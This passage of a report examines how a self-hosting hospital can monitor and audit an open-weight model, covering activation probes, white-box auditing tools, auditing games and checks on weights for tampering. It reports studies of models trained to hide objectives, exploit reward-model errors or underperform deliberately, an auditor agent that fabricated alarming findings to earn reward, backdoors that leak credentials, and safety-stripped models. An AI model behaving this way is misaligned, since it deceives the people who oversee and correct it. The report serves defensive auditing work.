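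The first version of IBM's plug-in was slow. In May 2026, Yu, Xiong and colleagues tested it on vLLM at one request per second, capturing every layer (*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*). The median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, against 12 to 34 without the plug-in. The plug-in made the model wait while it copied each set of activations, and it prevented the engine from replaying its recording. IBM has since rewritten the plug-in, and Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, say that the November version keeps the recording on by default and slows generation only a little, though they give no figure. The new version includes an example probe that scores the risk that an agent's next step follows a planted instruction.

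Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, a tool that copies activations to a reserved area of the graphics processor's memory and moves them out in the background. It works with vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, and they tested it mainly on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. It slowed batch jobs by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average. But the connection between the graphics processor and the rest of the computer limits how fast the activations can be moved. When they captured 325 sets of values at once during prompt processing, that processing took roughly seven to eight times as long. DMI-Lib can skip some requests when it falls behind, but those requests then go unmonitored.

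A monitor can compute its score on the graphics processor and export only that score, which takes a few bytes, instead of the activations. OrigaMI, a system by Blum and colleagues, adds the probe to the recorded sequence. Across nine applications and four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, it reduced throughput by 1.84% on average, and probes that read a single layer were among the applications that reduced it least. OrigaMI is a prototype for vLLM, so a hospital that uses another engine, such as Ollama, would have to adapt it.

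Even a fast probe can miss part of the text. Engines often keep the results for text they have already processed, so if the nurse asks a second question about the same letter, the engine doesn't compute the letter's activations again. *ProbeX*, a small open-source project, measured this on requests that shared their opening text. Probes that read tokens in the middle of the prompt missed 94.4% of what they should have read, while probes on the last token were unaffected. To cover the missed text, the hospital would have to save its scores from the first pass or make the engine recompute everything. *ProbeX* found that recomputing cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

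### When the data or the model changes

A probe that a hospital trains on two-page letters may fail if the assistant later reads whole patient files. Kramár and colleagues found this problem at Google while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. New ways of combining the token scores solved much of the problem, but the probes also needed more varied training data, and determined attackers who adapted to the probes could still evade them.

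A probe can fail completely when the subject changes. Sadhu and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.849 when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but 0.728 when tested on kinds of data not used in training. When they trained it only on general safety data and tested it on regulatory compliance, or the other way round, it did no better than chance.

A change to the model can also make a probe less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models, changed the models in twelve ways and retested the same probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases after quantisation, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Probes for personal data were the most fragile.

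Duan also found that realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no new labels, fixed all 111 of the stale probes that needed it. A self-hoster who keeps the model frozen avoids the problem, but one who fine-tunes it should retest every probe before deploying the new version.

### What the alerts cost

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Everything the probe flags can then go to a second check, perhaps a larger model. If that check catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 200 harmless requests remain flagged.

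| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

The second check wrongly dismisses nine or ten real cases and removes 98% of the false alarms. It runs on only about 1% of the traffic, which keeps it affordable. Kramár and colleagues used a similar arrangement, in which a language model judged only the prompts for which the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

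If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert and can review for six hours a day, the probe's 10,094 alerts take 140 working days to review, and the 286 that remain after the second check take four. A bank that handles a million requests every day would therefore need 140 reviewers on duty each day without the second check, or four with it.

At 1,000 letters a day, the hospital would take almost three years to reach a million requests. The probe alone would raise about ten alerts a day, or 50 minutes of work, and adding the second check would reduce that to about two alerts a week. The hospital could manage either workload, but if 99% of the ten daily alerts are false, staff will soon learn to dismiss them. If the assistant holds back a flagged letter until somebody has looked at it, somebody has to be available at night. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, however few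 alerts there are. The hospital would probably have to give the job to staff already on duty, or let the assistant block the letter automatically and have the nurse write it by hand.

The arithmetic assumes that the second check makes its mistakes independently. If an attack is worded so that both the probe and the larger model miss it, the combination will miss more than the table suggests. Recall is also the hardest figure to establish, because the hospital has plenty of ordinary letters for measuring false alarms but few real attacks. If it plants 100 test attacks and the probe catches 95, the true recall for attacks of that kind could be from about 89% to 98%, and real attackers may write differently.

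### The Rakuten deployment

The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses probes in a live product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by staff at both companies, describes the system. Rakuten wanted to find personal data in messages users send to its AI agents and remove it before any further processing. The system had to work in English and Japanese, miss as little of this data as possible, and mark the exact words to delete.

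Goodfire trained on examples written by a language model, because for privacy reasons it could not use real customers' messages. It tested the resulting monitor on both artificial messages and real ones from Rakuten. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that runs alongside the main one as a "sidecar". A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the sidecar's activations, converts each token's vector into a list of 32,768 numbers. Nearly all of these are zero, and single entries tend to match recognisable concepts. From this list, a classifier labels the token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

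Performance fell much more for the probes that used raw activations than for those that used the autoencoder when they moved from artificial to real messages. The best probe reached an F1 score of 96%, a measure that combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but Goodfire calculates that the probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1.

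Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in these comparisons, but it also published one less favorable to probes. It fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older and much smaller text model, on the same artificial examples. DeBERTa found as many items as the best probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. The jump from 51% to 96% therefore comes at least partly from training a classifier for the task instead of writing a prompt, and a deployer can train one without activations. Goodfire's case for probes is that a company already running the sidecar can add new ones at almost no cost. The autoencoder's advantage may not carry over to other tasks either. Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said in the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that probes on raw activations had done better in many other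 cases.

Rakuten's probe reads the sidecar's activations, and Deng says the system is partly meant to keep private data from reaching outside providers. A company that rents a closed model could install the same system in front of it. The best-documented commercial use of probes is therefore a good argument for running a small open-weight model as a monitor, but it gives little reason to self-host the main model.

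### Does a probe beat a classifier that reads the text?

A guard model, a separate model that checks prompts or answers for harmful content, needs only the text, so a hospital can use one wherever its main model runs. Probes take far less computation because they use activations the main model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes roughly matched medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that could lead to serious harm, while using about a millionth of the computation.

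Probes are also more accurate in some comparisons. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters had an F1 score of 86.9% on a standard test of harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9%. But such results can depend on the training data. Sadhu and colleagues' probe beat every off-the-shelf guard model when they trained it on the kind of data used in the test, which the guard models had not been trained on. On unfamiliar data, it only tied with a classifier that counts words.

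They also found a weakness that probes and guard models share. When they deleted or replaced the written rule that a text was supposed to comply with, the detectors' accuracy did not change. The detectors were recognising scenarios that looked like violations, without applying the rule. Only models that reasoned step by step avoided this. Neither a probe nor a fast guard model is therefore a safe choice if the hospital wants to enforce its own rule, such as never stating a diagnosis that the doctor has not yet discussed with the patient.

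A probe should help most when it is meant to detect a property of the model that doesn't show in the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) studied such a property in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They gave four open-weight models a hint in one task and a planted instruction in another, and trained monitors to predict whether it had changed the model's answer. The models wrote no reasoning for the monitors to read. On the hint task, monitors that used the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

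They then had the same model reread the finished conversation in a different format, and trained the monitors on the activations from that rereading. Monitors trained on the original activations were better by at most 0.014, although the advantage was larger when rewording the prompt would have changed the model's answer. The hospital could therefore save only the text and run it through a copy of the model overnight. That would be too late to stop a bad answer, but the hospital would not need to modify its live engine. A customer of a managed host could do the same with downloaded weights.

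A deployer can sometimes monitor one model by probing another. Dong and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B detected planted instructions in other models' conversations about as well as those models' own probes. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* proposes that programmers who use closed coding agents probe an open-weight model while it reviews the code.

The evidence is mixed on whether activations can predict what a model will do next. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares activation probes with trained text classifiers at forecasting whether an agent will take an unauthorised action. In development tests, the probes scored higher on gpt-oss (0.82 against 0.79) and on two other models, but the text classifier scored higher on Gemma 4 (0.90 against 0.84). On fresh data, the probes scored 0.04 higher overall, which was within the margin of error. Their advantage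 on gpt-oss was clearer when a prompt pushed the model to disguise its reasoning. The probes then scored 0.88, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that read the reasoning and 0.71 for one that read only the actions.

This suggests that the hospital should start with a text classifier. Personal data and planted instructions both appear in the text, and at 1,000 letters a day a second model can read everything. A probe becomes worth the engineering effort when traffic is too heavy for that, when the system has to react before the model starts to answer, or when the hospital has reason to think the written reasoning omits something.

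## Do tools that look inside a model find problems that outside testing misses?

A probe detects one property, which somebody has to choose in advance and collect examples of. A hospital deciding between two models, or trying to find out why its assistant keeps inventing doses, may not know what to look for, so it has to investigate the model more broadly. It can do this from outside, by varying prompts and comparing the answers, or from inside, with white-box tools that read or change the model's activations or weights.

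Any customer can test a model from outside, but tools that look inside it require the weights. A self-hoster already has them, and a customer of a managed host can download a copy to inspect.

### What the tools do and what they need

The sparse autoencoder, which Rakuten's monitor uses to turn activations into a long list of mostly zeros, is also a common tool for investigating models. This network learns by trying to rebuild the original activations, h, from the list, f. In a common design, the two steps are

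f = max(0, E·h + a)

ĥ = D·f + c

where E, D, a and c are numbers that the network learns. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ × (the sum of the entries in f). The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. The cheapest solution is to give each common pattern its own entry, which is why single entries tend to match recognisable concepts. Another language model then labels each entry by reading the passages that activate it most.

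An autoencoder fits only the model it was trained on, and usually only one layer of it. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented one for Llama 3 8B, along with a desktop interface for exploring it. By February 2026 the company had deprecated the interface and the API. A hospital that picks a newer model has to find a published autoencoder for it or train its own.

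In steering, the investigator changes the model's activations and observes how its answers change. The investigator runs pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest replies to the same question, and subtracts the average activations for the dishonest replies from the average for the honest ones. Adding the resulting vector to h while the model writes should push it towards honesty. Steering needs no pre-trained parts, but the inference engine has to let the investigator alter activations.

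Some tools translate activations into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Both start as copies of the model being studied, so building an autoencoder for a model as large as Kimi K3 would mean training two more models of that size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for popular open models.

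Lenses take less computation. The logit lens takes activations from the middle of the model and applies the calculation that normally turns the final layer's activations into words. It needs only the weights, but it assumes that middle layers represent concepts in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens avoids this assumption by measuring how a small change to an activation would alter the output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), setting it up takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in h, or 4,096 passes per prompt for Qwen3-8B. This setup is needed only once per model.

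Finally, an investigator can compare a model with the base model its developer started from, since any difference between them came from the later training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that fine-tunes a limited share of the weights in both models on examples of some behaviour. A model that had already learned to hide a similar behaviour picks it up again more readily than its base does. The test distinguished all seven suspect models from their base, but the researchers had first dropped models that didn't show their hidden behaviour clearly enough. The investigator also has to guess roughly what the hidden behaviour involves and needs the base model's weights, which developers don't always publish.

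### How an auditing game works

Researchers need a model with known faults to test whether a tool can uncover hidden ones. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. The organisers can vary what the investigators may use and compare the results.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential early auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

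The game doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. A self-hosting hospital usually can't get that data. Another game from 2025 is stronger evidence that prompting alone can miss problems, because investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

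Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent, which starts each game with no memory of earlier ones.

### What AuditBench found

In AuditBench, released in February 2026, each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

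Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had displayed it. Many models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trained the models to imitate answers from which another model had removed the disclosure. The harsher method, called KTO, also penalised the original disclosures. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

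The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could chat with the target and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. Each combination of tool and target was run 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three most successful tools were black-box tools that present text to the model in an unusual way. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, the model continues text that isn't formatted as a conversation.

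When the agent had to write the inputs for these tools itself, they gave it no advantage. When a second model generated a large and varied set of inputs, which Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolding, success rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user persona sampling and 58.0% for text completion. The results for white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target:

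| How the target learned and hid its behaviour | White-box tools, on average, compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, milder training to hide it | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents, harsher training | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Conversations, milder training | About the same | Modest gain over chat |
| Conversations, harsher training | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

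Activation oracles and one form of steering were the best of the white-box tools. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any type of target. Steering towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced false admissions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

Sometimes a white-box tool made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose labels about AI governance led it to ask the right questions. But it found the same behaviour in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling, and in 15 with scaffolded text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box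 tools helped the agent find this. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs after the milder training, because the model kept writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

The success of these black-box tools is a point in favour of open weights because a self-hoster controls the exact text that enters the model, though advocates of white-box access usually give a different reason. A self-hoster can start the model's answer, have it write the user's side or remove the conversation format, all without reading activations. A closed model's customer often can't do these things, because the API normally accepts only complete messages and adds the markers that separate them. A managed host's customer can do them if the host accepts raw text.

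Text completion may succeed less often on real models than 58.0% suggests. Its best results came from targets that had learned their behaviour from documents, and those targets readily wrote similar documents. On the hardest targets, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. If the hospital's model resembled those targets, most audits of this kind would miss the problem with or without access to the weights.

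### Why useful evidence goes unused

In several cases the white-box tools detected the hidden behaviour, but the agent failed to use the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One target cheated at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed entries about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also underused black-box tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never used it.

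Raw internal outputs were too long and noisy for the agent to use. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the sparse autoencoder on 50 generic prompts and collected the 50 strongest entries for every token, which would produce 250,000 labels if each prompt were 100 tokens long. They had to build several filtering stages, including a language model that discarded tokens whose labels had no common theme. They refined the filters on targets whose secrets they knew. A hospital wouldn't have such targets unless it downloaded theirs.

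Evidence from inside a model can also make a report look better supported than it is. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For some reports, it had access to notes about the passage; for others, it had the output of white-box tools applied to another small model as it read the passage. The reports written with white-box output cited 10.1 pieces of evidence on average, against 3.9 for those written with notes, but reviewers rated their claims as less well grounded in the passage, at 3.25 out of 5 against 4.52.

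Yoo then supplied internal evidence that belonged to a different passage. The reports cited it almost as often, averaging 9.7 items each. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely correct about the policy but badly misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those reports warned that the evidence was weak. The setting favours outside evidence because the answers were all in the passage, and a stronger model might be more careful. But the hospital could make a similar mistake if it accepted an audit because the audit contained many readable labels. As an easy precaution, the hospital could give the auditor some internal evidence from an unrelated case and see whether the auditor notices.

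### Do planted behaviours resemble real faults?

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their behaviours in explicitly and narrowly, and that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's representations. Real faults can emerge gradually from the whole of training. Planted behaviours also vary in how easy they are to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted clinical biases in language models and used an agent to look for them. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it by prompting (correlation 0.79).

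In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran open-weight models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out surprising answers. An agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused each one. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short program could return. The program's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts, so the model had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

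Because the results of these experiments were known, they could be used to test tools that look inside a model. A second AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. It could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to optimise the use of the tools.

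Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviour gives investigators a clue that natural behaviour lacks. If a model is hiding a secret word, that word may show up in its activations when nothing in the prompt relates to it, so the investigator only has to look for what doesn't belong. When a real fault comes from something in the prompt, nothing looks out of place. The tools usually detected both the parameter names and the wrong range but didn't connect them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

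The test did exclude some uses of white-box tools. The predictor could read activations but not change them, since steering would have come close to running the experiment. Every behaviour also had a cause that an edit to the prompt could reveal, whereas the tools should be most useful where no such edit exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case of that kind. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's staff used natural language autoencoders to find instances in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Neither the answers nor the reasoning trace would have shown this directly. The staff supported the finding with other methods, but they couldn't check it against a known correct answer, since nobody has one for what a model believes.

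The hospital's invented doses are more like the program with misleading names, because hospital staff can edit the letter and run the model on it again. An investigation using Karvonen and colleagues' method costs one or two dollars in API fees. It works on both rented and self-hosted models, as long as the model version doesn't change during the investigation.

### A clinical audit by queries alone

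A hospital also uses models much simpler than a language model, and outside testing of those can be very thorough. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They then made three faulty copies of each model. Some underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

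GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, and all three misses were on the model with the smallest reversal. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that Liu and Yang could check failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. In 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted fault, it reported at least one problem. A purpose-written program found all 24 faults, although its authors knew which kinds to look for.

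Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the models, both neural networks. With the weights, its descriptions reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% without them. This suggests that the weights added little, but the comparison didn't test whether weights help to find faults. Neither network had a planted fault, and the faults in the faulty copies were in the software around the model, so the weights would not have contained them.

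These are not language models. An auditor can cover the important combinations of 25 clinical facts in a few thousand queries, but can't test a language model on every discharge letter that a doctor might write. A fault that depends on an unusual phrase could therefore go undetected after any practical number of prompts. White-box tools should be more useful for language models, if they can find a fault without first triggering it.

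### Why white-box tools may become more useful

Self-hosters may not always need an autoencoder or explainer made for their exact model. Language models contain units called neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to h, multiplied by how strongly the neuron activates. Researchers long thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they built sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. If neurons are readable after all, a self-hoster gets the parts it needs when it downloads the weights.

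In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that a neuron's positive and negative activations, treated separately, usually have one main job each. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that this is true of about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B. He presents the claim as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job, but he reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

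A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison.

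Researchers outside Goodfire have reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an investigator can trace a computation through about as few neurons as autoencoder entries. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its output connects these seemingly unrelated inputs, because it adds the name "John" for both. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

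Even when individual neurons are readable, a model uses too many of them for any hospital's staff to read by hand. The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept amount to 320 neurons in each layer for every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post about tests on 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

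The most relevant results for auditing so far come from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version and found that this helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. Using the neurons required no training or labelled examples. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. However, the hidden behaviours were planted, so the method still has to pass a test like the one Karvonen and colleagues set for the older tools.

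Better agents could do the reading and close part of the tool-to-agent gap. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind AuditBench's investigator, to conduct audits. In early attempts, the agent learned to fabricate alarming findings because those earned the highest reward. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and mixed in targets with no problems to find. The trained agent scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0, and hardly ever raised a false alarm. It learned to run controlled experiments instead of pressing the target to confess. But it worked by talking to the target, so better agents will improve outside testing too and may not widen the advantage of having the weights.

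Agents are also starting to work on weights directly. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted two or three bugs in each of 42 small neural networks and gave agents 25 minutes to repair them, without telling the agents that anything was wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most of the 19 models tested recovered between 10% and 38%. Extending the time to two hours raised Gemini 4 Neon's recovery from 25% to 83%. The largest of the 42 networks had 230 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B is about 35 times as large, and Kimi K3 is about 12,000 times as large.

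If agents learn to do the same with models of that size, a small self-hoster could run investigations that now need a research team. A hospital auditing a model today should start with varied prompts and controlled edits. If prompts can't settle a question, such as whether the model behaved well in a trial only because it recognised that it was being tested, the hospital can bring in white-box tools and someone who knows how to use them.

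## Can a deployer tell whether downloaded weights have been tampered with?

Before the hospital audits a model's behaviour, it should check whether the file it downloaded is the one the developer published. A customer who rents a model never has to do this, because the weights stay with the provider. A hospital that hosts its own model does, but it also has the means to do so.

### How a model reaches the hospital

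Suppose a developer releases a model that needs more memory than the hospital's machines have. A volunteer quantises it and uploads the smaller copy to Hugging Face, a popular public hub for models. Someone else fine-tunes that copy on medical text, and a third person merges the result with another fine-tune by averaging their weights. The hospital finds the merged copy, likes its benchmark scores and downloads it. The developer's name is still in the title, but three strangers have changed the weights. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note that people often run such a copy rather than the original release.

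Some of these changes deliberately remove safety training. "Abliterated" models, for example, have lost most of their ability to refuse requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey that found 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on Hugging Face. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. The hospital could end up with one because it was mislabeled, or because a pharmacist wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to discuss overdoses.

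A modified copy may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger does, such as a rare phrase, a customer's name or a future date. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, passed on a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that any edited copy can carry one. ProjectDiscovery built a small backdoored model as a demonstration, and Markovic reports that the model handed over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The company warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model. ProjectDiscovery sells security software, and its demonstration doesn't show how common backdoors are on public hubs, which nobody knows. But in several 2026 studies, researchers planted hidden behaviour in open-weight models without visibly reducing ordinary performance, so good benchmark scores can't rule out a backdoor.

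### Malicious code and hidden behaviour

Some older model formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, and a repository may include scripts next to the weights. Malicious code in either place is ordinary malware, so the hospital's security team can scan for it, accept only formats that store just numbers, such as safetensors, and open new models on an isolated machine.

A backdoor in a model's weights contains no code. An antivirus program finds only billions of numbers that look like any other model's, and the backdoor has no effect until the model runs on an input containing the trigger. A clean malware scan is therefore no evidence that the weights are free of backdoors. NVIDIA says it audits both the code and the weights of the models it packages for customers.

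### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If the hash of the hospital's file matches the developer's, the files are almost certainly identical. But an attacker who can replace the file on a web page may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a hash is only as trustworthy as the evidence for where it came from.

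A digital signature lets a deployer check whether downloaded weights have changed since the developer signed them. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. NVIDIA lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the whole bundle once, so a deployer can verify the weights, settings and tokenizer in one step.

In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", Markovic reports. Provenance is the record of where a file came from and who has changed it. Microsoft and NVIDIA reason that tests show how a model behaves but can't establish what it is. If a model comes without a signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

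This is sensible advice about the order of work. Checking a signature takes minutes and detects changes made by anyone between the developer and the hospital, whereas a backdoored model could simplify 500 trial letters perfectly if none contained the trigger. But a valid signature does not rule out a backdoor added by the developer. Zeng and colleagues stress that it establishes who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, not whether the file is safe.

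Hashes also can't distinguish legitimate changes from tampering. Quantising a model changes every file, as Messenger notes, so even a harmless quantised copy fails the comparison. The hospital can avoid this problem by downloading the signed original and doing the quantising itself. It should then record the new file's hash and check the file against it whenever the engine starts, because an intruder or an employee could alter the file later.

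### Comparing a copy with its base

If the hospital wants a fine-tune from a publisher it doesn't know, it can compare the fine-tune with the base model the publisher says it came from. Zeng and colleagues recommend this because fine-tuning and quantisation change many weights, while the tampering they studied made large changes to a few.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested whether the comparison can also reveal what a change does. The researchers planted backdoors in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, subtracted the base model's weights from the altered ones, and used a refined Jacobian lens to translate the main differences into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

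The researchers describe this score as a way to compare methods, not a detector, so it has no false-positive rate. They knew which word to look for, while the hospital's staff would have to spot it among unrelated words from every layer. The researchers also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. Every method they tried, whether it compared weights, activations or outputs, failed against at least one backdoor designed to evade it.

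### Scanning weights without a reference

Publishers don't always name the base model, and some name the wrong one. Several scanners therefore examine a suspect file on its own.

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for edited weights at Microsoft Research with the help of AI agents. It takes five measurements that show whether any neuron in one of the model's last layers has abnormal weights, and combines them into a probability that someone has edited the file. They collected 114 edited files, all made from three base models, and 103 clean public models. They used 151 of these to fit the detector and the other 66 to test it. It caught 32 of the 35 edited files in the test and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones.

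They also gave each of the 217 files to two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to inspect each one. GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits but declined to give a verdict on almost every clean file. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean files but also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, checks the weights, searches for triggers and tests the model's outputs. It labelled four of five tampered files "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files, so a hospital that accepted only files without a warning would have rejected all 22.

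An earlier Microsoft scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has the model generate text without a prompt, because it may repeat examples it memorised when someone planted the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results on backdoors that always produce the same output.

| Scanner | Files in the test | Tampered files found | Clean files wrongly flagged |
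|---|---|---|---|
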